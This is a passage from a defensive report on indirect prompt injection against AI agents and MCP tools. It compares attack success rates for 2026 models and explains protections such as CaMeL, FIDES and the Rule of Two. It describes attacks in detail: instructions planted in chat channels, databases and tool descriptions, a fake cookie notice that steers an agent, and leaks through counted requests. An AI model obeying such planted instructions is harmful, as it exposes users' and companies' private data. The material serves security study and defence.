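The rates of 3.77% and 0.21% are the average results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection. The figures in the other columns are calculated from these rates on the assumption that attempts are independent, which real attempts rarely are.

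The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it can greatly overestimate the risk from repeated attacks. According to VentureBeat, in February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attack on an agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would reach 78.6% by about the eighth independent attempt, but in the test it took 200 attempts.

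The most likely reason is that some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half, the average would be 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attack would have succeeded at least once in about 43% of them, not the 63% that the formula gives for a 1% average. Applying the formula to the average overstates the share of scenarios in which an attack eventually succeeds whenever the chance varies between scenarios.

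Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise as the attack goes on. But resending the same text to a model that always gives the same answer does not improve the overall chance of success. A vendor may also notice repeated failures and block the sender before a later attempt works.

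The most worrying dependence is between victims, because thousands of companies use the same few models. An attacker can practise on a personal account and then send a working attack to all of them. A success rate of 0.1% might mean that one attack in a thousand works at random, or that one wording works nearly every time, in which case the attacker has to find it only once.

### Results for the models of 2026

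An attack success rate depends on who the attacker was, how many attempts they had, and what kind of agent they attacked, so no single figure describes how well a model resists. In a restricted coding environment, for example, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed, even without extra safeguards. When the model was used as a computer-use agent, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* reports an overall rate of 10.7% for the same model on another benchmark, LivePI.

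The following results are for newer models. Each row describes a different test, so the rows do not form a ranking.

| Model | Kind of agent | Attacks and attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Several, in OpenAI's own scenarios | Automated attacks based on GPT-Red, averaged over single attempts | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Coding, tool use and computer use | 1,810 selected Gray Swan attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% | OpenAI |
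| Claude Opus 5 | A general Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

Improvements over earlier models are more meaningful than the gaps between companies, because each developer gave its old and new models the same test. On OpenAI's own scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 18 times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On the Gray Swan attacks, Sol's failure rate was 27.0%, compared with 8.5% for Astra. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a failure rate of 5.5% for the previous Claude Opus, version 4.8, on the general Gray Swan test. On the coding test, Opus 4.8 had a failure rate of 2.09%, about five times that of Fable 5, according to Digital Applied (2026).

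OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.99% of direct attacks, but that figure has little bearing on data theft through email or documents. Results for indirect attacks vary more within the GPT-6 family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a failure rate of 2.87%. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, Sol fails against indirect attacks about 14 times as often as Astra. A company that switches models to save money or time could therefore face many more successful attacks than it expects.

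OpenAI's own scenarios and the Gray Swan attacks both have limits. GPT-Red's attacks helped to train the models that OpenAI then tested against them, so a good score may partly reflect familiarity with GPT-Red's methods. The Gray Swan attacks came from competitions held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so competitors had little or no chance to adapt them to Astra. An attacker targeting Astra directly might succeed more often.

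An agent with no failures in the 129 browser scenarios could still fail in use. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations it would face, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all of them without a failure. Attackers, however, don't choose scenarios at random but look for the unusual one that works. The Decoder's "may have solved" is a fair description of this one test, but not of browser agents in general.

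One of OpenAI's other tests supports this caution. The company gave agents a browsing task and access to a simulated message board, which contained instructions to disclose private information and act improperly in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions in 52% of samples, although it had resisted 96.23% of attacks in the tests of indirect prompt injection. GPT-6 Astra followed none of them. OpenAI had revised the message board to provoke this behaviour, so 52% does not represent the rate in ordinary use, but the unfamiliar setting exposed a weakness in Sol that the standard tests had mostly missed.

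PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one in which any attack has worked on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real ones. The company has an interest in showing that its attacks are the strongest. But if the claim is true, the zero success rates on other benchmarks reflected their choice of attacks as well as the model's strength.

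The models in the table already have successors. Anthropic announced the latest Fable model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. Newer models usually resist attacks better, but not always. In the July tool-poisoning tests, attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Large 2, so a company can't assume that an upgrade is safer.

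A model that resists attackers can still send data to the wrong place by mistake. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and measured how often it caused harm by mistake. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, it sent data where it should not have gone in 4.3% of the relevant tests, compared with 14.1% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding those instructions lowered Sol's rate but not Astra's, which was 4.5%. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so rates in ordinary use should be lower, but a company could lose data this way with no attacker involved.

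### Can better training make the risk acceptable?

The AI laboratories and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre largely agree that prompt injection remains unsolved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 late that year, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". It said it aimed for a future in which agents can do valuable work "without significant prompt injection risk", which allows for some remaining risk.

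Sources differ on whether a low failure rate is ever enough to rely on. In a December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to plan for successful attacks, because training can't separate instructions from data inside a model. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The best argument for the laboratories' defences is how quickly they have improved. OpenAI's failure rate on its own tests of indirect prompt injection fell from 3.77% to 0.21% between two models released within months of each other. Training against stronger attackers should also strengthen defences. After the release of Opus 5, Boris Cherny of Anthropic went further, saying that the model's training, probes and Claude Code's Auto Mode together bring the success rate of attacks down to "~0", as quoted in ClawSouls'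 *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*.

Companies accept many risks they can't eliminate. Employees fall for fraudulent emails and banks lose money to card fraud, but companies still use email and cards. By this reasoning, an agent that resists attacks better than a careful employee would be safe enough for the same work.

The comparison with employees is useful but incomplete, because copies of a model share the same weaknesses. An attacker can test a message on one copy before sending it to the rest. A fraudulent email that fools one employee will usually fail with most of the others, since different people fall for different tricks. A company also can't undo the theft of a customer list the way a bank can refund a fraudulent payment.

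A small failure rate can also add up. If a large company's agents processed planted instructions 24,000 times a year, and each attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, about 2.4 would succeed in an average year. That might be tolerable if each success exposed one meeting title, but not if each exposed the payroll. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends on the number of attempts and the data exposed, as well as the model's failure rate.

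A more basic difficulty favours David C's position for now. Insurers and banks can estimate their losses from long records of what real criminals do. For prompt injection, the available success rates come from attackers that the developers chose, and *The Attacker Moves Second* found that a better attacker could raise a rate from near zero to above 90%. Today's models have faced much harder tests than those older defences did, so an increase that large seems less likely. But no published test provides an upper limit on what an unknown attacker could achieve.

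Better training is still worthwhile because it stops most crude attacks, makes it harder for attackers to find ones that work, and reduces how often a company has to depend on its other defences. OpenAI intends GPT-Red to work alongside human testing, layered safeguards and live monitoring. For a low-value task, such as summarising public web pages, the remaining risk may already be small enough. But an agent that can open the payroll and send email needs a limit on what it can disclose, and that limit must hold even when the model follows an attacker's instruction.

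## Can a system be built so that an obeyed injection leaks nothing?

The simplest way to limit a fooled agent is to withhold one of the things a thief needs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- **B:** it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data"
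- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally"

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with a fresh context, the agent must not run on its own. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

Meta based the rule partly on the lethal trifecta. Properties A and B closely match two parts of the trifecta, but C is broader because it includes changing things as well as sending data out. The rule therefore also covers an agent that an attacker could trick into deleting files.

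Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, which has all three properties. A developer could let it read only emails from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real private data, let it write only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

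Evoke Security (2025) objects that the rule makes an agent less useful by removing a property, and that relying on approvals shifts the burden to users. Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), Meta's diagram labels any two properties together "Safe", which goes further than the rule's text. Meta promises only to prevent the most serious consequences, and an agent with no private data could still obey a stranger's instruction to post spam.

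For a company, the bigger problem is that the rule is as coarse as the trifecta. It correctly flags the agent in the invoice scenario as needing supervision, but it treats a supplier's bank details, which the outside server needs, the same as the thirty invoices, which the server doesn't need. More elaborate designs are meant to separate the two automatically.

### Separating the planner from the reader

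In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a colleague a summary. A privileged model sees the request but not the notes. It plans to find the notes, have them summarised, and email the summary to the colleague. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary, but has no tools. Ordinary software passes the summary to the email tool without showing it to the privileged model.

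If the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger, the quarantined model may obey, but it can only write text. The privileged model, which chooses the actions, never reads the instruction.

This protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan that reads a chat channel, asks the quarantined model for Bob's email address, and sends Bob the time of a meeting. An attacker could post a message in the channel that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The agent would then follow its plan exactly and send the meeting time to the attacker.

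### How CaMeL follows the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds a check on the data. The name stands for Capabilities for Machine Learning. It works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies the tool calls, their order and any choices between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
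3. When a step requires understanding a piece of text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name but can't see its value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call. Each policy is a short Python function that people write in advance.

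In Bob's case, a policy could require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the company directory. The interpreter would then reject any address taken from the chat channel, even Bob's real one, because the policy depends on where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's, they stay with the data and restrict where the program can send it.

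Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. Many of the failures came from treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. At the speeds of OpenAI's older GPT-4, having the quarantined model process ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. In their own tests, reusing plans for common requests and reading structured data with ordinary software cut the time and the amount of text processed by up to half.

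### How FIDES labels trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar ideas, but it chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole plan in advance. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks data and restricts where it may go. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it.

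The system combines labels cautiously. Anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and, as under Myers and Liskov's rule, the result's readers are only those whom every source allows. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*:

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model extract information from the text, or open the variable and read the text. If it opens the variable, FIDES treats the whole context as untrusted from then on and restricts what the agent can do.

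Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner can get a yes or no from the quarantined model without reading the emails itself, and that answer can't contain an attacker's instructions. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

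FIDES then applies two main policies. An important action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if trusted information led to it. Data can go to a destination only if everyone who can read it there is entitled to the data. This second policy addresses the third question that ordinary access control leaves out. It limits the damage from prompt injection by blocking any transfer that the labels forbid, but Costa and colleagues note that it doesn't prevent injection by itself, since planted text can still influence the agent.

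They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The task figures below come from runs without attacks. The attack counts exclude cases that the researchers thought AgentDojo had wrongly scored as successes.

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
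| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Hiding untrusted text prevented most attacks, but only the policies stopped them all. The policies also kept agents from completing many tasks. Across the four settings, they cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES with policies completed 50%, so hiding text recovered some of the loss. It recovered more with a better model, OpenAI's o1, with which FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies.

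The researchers used a fixed style of attack. This matters less here than in a test of a filter, because the policies check labels rather than wording, so a more persuasive email is no more likely to get past them. The labels are a more serious concern. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would appear. A company has to label its data without that knowledge.

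### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks of information-flow control. Tests usually let the unprotected agent act freely, but real products often ask the user to approve important actions. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need, assuming that users approved legitimate actions and stopped harmful ones.

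The PRUDENTIA agent builds on FIDES and gives the planner the labels and policies, so that it can look for a permitted way to do the task. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval before every important action. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 over all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

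PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This is risky because the system will also trust any instruction planted in the email, so the user has to check the whole text, including anything that is hard to see.

### Screens, and agents that give orders to other agents

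Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before deciding where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner predict what might appear and write a branch for each possibility. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of the leading models.

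An attacker couldn't add actions to these plans, but could influence which branch the agent took. In one demonstration, the researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to a site the attacker controlled. Labels help less here than with email, because "click at this position" could do almost anything, so a policy can't easily tell which clicks are dangerous.

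Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap where agents delegate work to one another. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents, each protected separately by CaMeL, to send a colleague a Slack message summarising the applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both stuck to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent, which sent messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

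The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap between agents in this test, but the gap means that a guarantee for each agent doesn't extend to the whole group.

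Another extension checks the plan before the agent does anything. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, converts a CaMeL plan into a map of everything that could happen when it runs, and tests the map against written rules. One rule for payments is:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path". The rule therefore forbids any payment in which untrusted data determined the recipient or the amount. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner an example of how, and the planner can try again. This avoids wasting time on a plan that would fail near the end. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops to analyse them, so it may reject some safe plans.

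### What developers can use now

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An instruction planted in a report might lead it to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. FIDES would let the agent open the file but label the contents private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so FIDES would stop the post and ask the user, even though the model had obeyed the attacker.

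Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes further experimental support in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, and in GitHub's MCP server. The server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post publicly by itself, which would have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. The labels use metadata fields that MCP already has, so software that can't process them still works. Copilot CLI doesn't yet cover all of GitHub's tools or support labels from other MCP servers.

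Both labels for private repositories are simplifications. An employee can paste a customer's bug report into a private repository, and the system would treat any instructions in the report as trusted.

The default settings in Agent Framework can also leave confidential data unprotected. According to the announcement, the software treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default, untrusted and public. Both defaults treat the data as public, so if a developer forgot to label a payroll tool, the confidentiality check would not stop the agent from posting salaries online. The untrusted label, which is meant to limit an attacker's influence rather than keep data secret, might still block some actions.

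### The thirty invoices again

Suppose the finance team in the invoice scenario had used a system like CaMeL. The company labels its invoices as readable only by the finance team. It labels each supplier's name and bank details as readable by the finance team and the outside checking service. An analyst asks the agent to check one supplier, and the planner writes:

```python
supplier = find_supplier("Northgate Paper")
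reply = check_bank_details(
    name=supplier.name,
    account=supplier.account,
)
```

The policy compares each argument's label with the destination. The service may read both, so the call goes ahead.

The attacker then changes the tool's description to request a summary of thirty unpaid invoices. If the planner follows it, the new plan fetches the invoices, has the quarantined model summarise them, and adds the summary to the call as an extra argument:

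| Argument | Who may read it | Can the checking service receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's name | Finance team and checking service | Yes |
| Supplier's account | Finance team and checking service | Yes |
| Summary of thirty invoices | Finance team | No |

The summary carries the same label as the invoices, however the model words it. The interpreter therefore blocks the call, and the invoices stay inside the company even though the model obeyed the injection.

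This only works if the policy specifies what the service may receive. A policy that just checked whether the service was an approved destination would let the summary through. The company also has to write this policy itself. Microsoft's design allows an MCP server to supply policies for its own tools, which saves work when the server is trustworthy, but here it would let the attacker decide what their own server could receive.

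The poisoned description causes another problem because the planner reads it. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning from the attacks that these systems and PRUDENTIA are meant to stop. But *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP lets text from outside servers influence the model's choices before any tool runs. Separating the planner from untrusted emails and documents therefore doesn't protect it from untrusted text in the tool list.

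That mistake can also defeat the check on the invoices. If only trusted information led to a call, some policies let the agent send data to people who aren't on the data's list of readers, on the assumption that the user wanted this. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel works this way. If the company used the same exception for the checking service, the system would treat the attacker's description as trusted and release the invoices.

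The company could close this gap by applying the list of readers without exceptions. It should also give the planner only descriptions that someone at the company has written or reviewed. Otherwise, an attacker could still change the plan in ways the labels allow, such as by sending the invoices to the wrong person in the finance team.

### Who writes the rules?

Every tool needs labels for the data it returns and a policy for the data it receives. Tallam and Miller warn that a company with hundreds of tools could end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. However, someone still has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool.

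Microsoft suggests a shortcut based on the hints that MCP servers can give about their tools, for example that a tool only reads data. This would work for honest servers, but a malicious one could give false hints.

A label assigned in good faith can still be wrong. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to determine who could read it, although somebody might have forwarded it to others. The system will block useful work if a label is too strict and allow data to leak if it is too loose.

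Willison raised a related objection in 2025, that designs like CaMeL didn't help people who combine tools themselves. An application's developer can write policies for a fixed set of tools, but not for a server that an employee adds later. Microsoft's gateway partly solves this problem for companies whose staff can write the rules, but does little for an employee acting alone.

### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

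For some tasks, such as paying the bill in an attached file or working through a shared inbox, the planner must read the text before it can choose the actions. CaMeL can't base a new plan on such text, while FIDES can read it but must then block important actions or ask for approval.

Costa and colleagues found that these tasks made up 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks. Many of FIDES's failures in banking were therefore intended, because the system is designed to stop a file's contents from determining where money is sent.

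Some of these tasks can be made possible with a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list. The agent could sort incoming emails into meeting requests, complaints and invoices, and follow a plan for each type. An attacker could still make it choose the wrong type, so every plan has to be one the company would accept in response to a stranger's email.

### Releasing private data on purpose

Companies also have to send private data to outsiders such as lawyers and auditors, which security researchers call declassification. An information-flow system needs some way to allow this, but any exception gives attackers a target. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify a document for all purposes, because whether sharing is appropriate usually depends on the situation. PRUDENTIA instead prompts the user about each transfer.

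Such requests can become frequent, because labels spread. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer two emails, one from Priya with confidential sales figures and one from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The system rightly stops the agent from sending Marco the figures. But if the agent keeps one label for its whole context, it must also ask before telling Marco something harmless, such as the date of a meeting. Handling each email in a separate context, or hiding the figures in a variable until the agent needs them, would avoid these needless requests.

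### Answers and signals that carry information

Labels control where data goes, but they don't ensure that an answer is true. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which the agent would send without breaking any policy. In the invoice scenario, the outside server could return a reply confirming a fraudster's bank details as valid. Even if the system labelled that reply untrusted, the analyst might still pay the fraudster.

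An answer can also leak data by itself, as Copilot's did in the EchoLeak attack. The basic design by Costa and colleagues treats answers to the user as harmless, although developers can choose to have the system check them. To stop such leaks, a company would need to treat every image and link in an answer as a possible destination for leaked data. Microsoft suggests treating links to sites that aren't on an approved list as public channels.

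Agents can leak smaller amounts of information through their behaviour. Tallam and Miller describe a program that takes a secret number and makes that many harmless web requests. No request contains the number, but anyone who counts the requests learns it. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks either. It guarantees only that the agent won't copy protected data directly to a forbidden destination, because preventing every indirect leak would rule out too many useful actions.

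A single yes-or-no signal reveals only one bit, but an attacker could combine many of them. Twenty-seven are enough to identify an eight-digit account number, since they can distinguish 2²⁷ (about 134 million) values and there are only 100 million such numbers. The attacker would need a plan that produced the right signals and a way to observe them, which is much harder than having the agent email the number. Limiting how often a plan can repeat an action would make it harder still.

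### Code the policies cannot see

CaMeL and FIDES check a tool call before it reaches the tool, and they rely on the tool to then do what it should. The `postmark-mcp` theft would have passed this check, because the server's own code added the hidden recipient after receiving a legitimate call.

A program can also bypass the check by sending commands straight to a tool, as a researcher's test program did through the local pipe in Claude for Chrome. If the agent's own software had been applying a policy, it would never have checked those commands.

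## Which everyday controls help, and who is responsible for them?

Systems that track data with labels are still experimental, so most companies depend on controls their administrators already know, such as permissions, approval steps and network filters. These controls rarely check whether everyone at the data's destination is entitled to see it, but each can stop some thefts by denying the attacker something they need.

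The table compares these controls with known attacks. The verdicts are based on how each attack worked, not on tests, and apply only if the company has set up the control correctly.

| Control | Would have stopped | Would have missed | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | The Supabase leak, if the agent had read-only access | `postmark-mcp`, which needed only permission to send email | The company, if the server offers narrow permissions |
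| Separate agents for separate data | The GitHub leak, and the bank balance sent to a weather server | The Copilot Studio theft, because the agent's job involved both strangers' emails and customer records | The company |
| List of approved servers | The fake Postgres and Supabase packages | The invoice scenario, because the company had approved the server | The company |
| Fixed tool descriptions, with review of changes | The WhatsApp rug pull and the invoice scenario | The WhatsApp attack that used a planted message | The host's developer, or a company with its own gateway |
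| Limits on outbound destinations | The Copilot Studio theft, which used an outside email address | EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which used approved Microsoft services | The company and the host's developer |
| Human approval | The GitHub leak, if the owner had read the proposed change | EchoLeak, which needed no tool call to send data, and `postmark-mcp`, which altered emails after approval | The host's developer and the user |
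| Inspection of outgoing data | Probably the Supabase leak, because access tokens are easy to recognise | The salary in the GitHub leak, if the software looked only for credentials | The company or the server's author |
| Tokens valid for one server | A server reusing an employee's token elsewhere | All the prompt injection attacks above | The authors of clients, servers and login systems |

### Narrower permissions and separate agents

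A token for a remote server carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends that an agent start with a few low-risk scopes and request others only when it needs them. But if a server doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the guidance's fallback is for the client to request every scope the server lists, leaving the user and the login system to narrow them down. When a later task needs another scope, the client should request it together with all the earlier ones, so that nothing stops working. An agent's permissions therefore tend to grow the longer it runs.

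Companies can also give an agent too much access at the start. On 30 April 2026, the NSA and five other agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, released joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It gives the example of a calendar agent that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. It also warns against checking permissions only when a system starts, because the agent may then rely on a permission that no longer applies.

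Separate agents help when two kinds of data never need to be used together. The NSA's May 2026 guidance on MCP recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that a weather tool would be in a different group from one that reads health or financial records. This separation would have kept the weather server away from the bank balance. Reviewing each server separately would not have done so, because risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server", as the protocol's maintainers wrote in a post on tool hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

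The separation also has to cover messages between agents, which can carry planted instructions, so the joint guidance recommends strict controls on each handover.

### Approved servers and fixed descriptions

A list of approved servers works well against impostors if someone confirms who publishes each server. The list also needs upkeep, because the NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, so their flaws may go unfixed. Microsoft recommends that every outside server have a named owner within the company and that administrators enable only the tools an agent needs.

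Reviewers may find it hard to examine a server in advance. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers from two public directories and reached 76. Of these, 63 required a login before showing their tools, so an outside scanner could not check the tool descriptions for planted instructions. The scanner found nothing malicious in the seven servers it could check, but seven is far too few to show that poisoned descriptions are rare. A company can check more servers by signing in with a test account that has no access to real data, although a dishonest server could show that account a harmless description.

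Approval also has to cover later changes to a tool's description or arguments. To detect them, software stores the approved text, or a hash of it (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does), and compares it with the new version each time the server sends its list of tools. If they differ, the software withholds the tool from the model until someone has reviewed the change.

Microsoft's *MCP03* recommends a review of this kind. It is a guide to the tool-poisoning entry in a list of MCP risks from OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks. The guide also advises companies to pin each server to a particular version and never to install whichever is the latest.

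Fixed descriptions create work for reviewers because updates to public servers often change several tools at once. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a program that sits between agents and servers, is designed to compare each tool's format with an approved baseline and rank the differences by severity. Reviewers could then examine a new free-text argument before a minor change to an existing one. The gateway also blocks a call if one of its own checks fails to run.

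The July 2026 revision lets servers specify how long a client may reuse their list of tools before fetching it again. This saves traffic, but it doesn't guarantee that tool descriptions stay the same, because the server sets the period and can send different text when it ends.

Locking a tool's description doesn't stop the server's code from changing. The `postmark-mcp` package could have kept the same description while its code began to copy emails. Two other checks might have prevented that theft. A company that asked Postmark about the package before approving it would have learned that it wasn't official. A company that had pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless code until someone reviewed the update, in which the added line would have been fairly easy to find. But pinning also delays security fixes, and it doesn't help with remote servers, whose operators can change the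 code without customers seeing it.

### Limits on where data goes

Microsoft's guide recommends that companies block MCP servers from contacting unapproved addresses. This stops a malicious server from sending files straight to an attacker's website, but it doesn't prevent theft through an approved service.

The NSA recommends a more precise filter, a proxy that checks outgoing requests against specific web addresses and permitted request types. If the company allows only exact addresses, an attacker can't add stolen text to the end of one. The proxy would need to decrypt the traffic to enforce this, because encryption normally hides everything except the site's name. Allowing only exact addresses is also impractical for a search engine, where the address usually has to include the user's query. And the proxy can't control what a remote server's operator does with the data it receives.

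Data loss prevention software checks the content as well as the destination. Microsoft says its Purview product can inspect the arguments of a tool call and block sensitive data. In the invoice scenario, such a check might have found account numbers in an argument that was supposed to help detect fraud. It works best on data with a regular format, such as card numbers or access tokens, so it might miss plans for a corporate takeover described in ordinary words.

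### Why a token should work at only one server

Suppose an employee's agent connects to an outside translation server and to the company's expenses server, and that both accept tokens from the same login system. If a token worked at either server, the translation server's operator could take the one it received and use it to read the employee's expenses. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prevents this by tying each token to one server, called its audience:

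1. The client requests a token and names the server it wants to use.
2. The login system issues a token marked for that server.
3. The server checks the mark and refuses any token meant for another service.

The expenses server would therefore refuse a token issued for the translation server. The mark on the token gives no protection unless the server checks it. Clients have had to name the server since the June 2025 revision, but WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, reports that developers still often leave out both this step and the server's check.

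A server also must not forward the employee's token to another system. If the expenses server needs data from an accounting service, it must get a separate token for that service. Otherwise, the accounting service's logs might show the request as coming from the wrong program, and someone with a stolen token could use the expenses server to reach the data.

These rules limit what a dishonest server can do with a token, but they don't stop a hijacked agent, because the agent has a valid token for each of its servers and can copy data from one to another without breaking them. The rules also have no effect on servers that don't use tokens. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional, and its rules don't apply to local servers that use standard input and output.

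### What the July 2026 revision adds

The July 2026 revision of MCP made six changes to authorisation. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, that these changes apply established login practices and don't introduce a new security model.

The clearest protection is against a mix-up attack. A client may deal with many login systems, one of which an attacker might control. The attack works like this:

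1. The employee starts to sign in through the attacker's login system.
2. That system redirects the browser to an honest one, where the employee approves the access.
3. The honest system returns a temporary code to the client.
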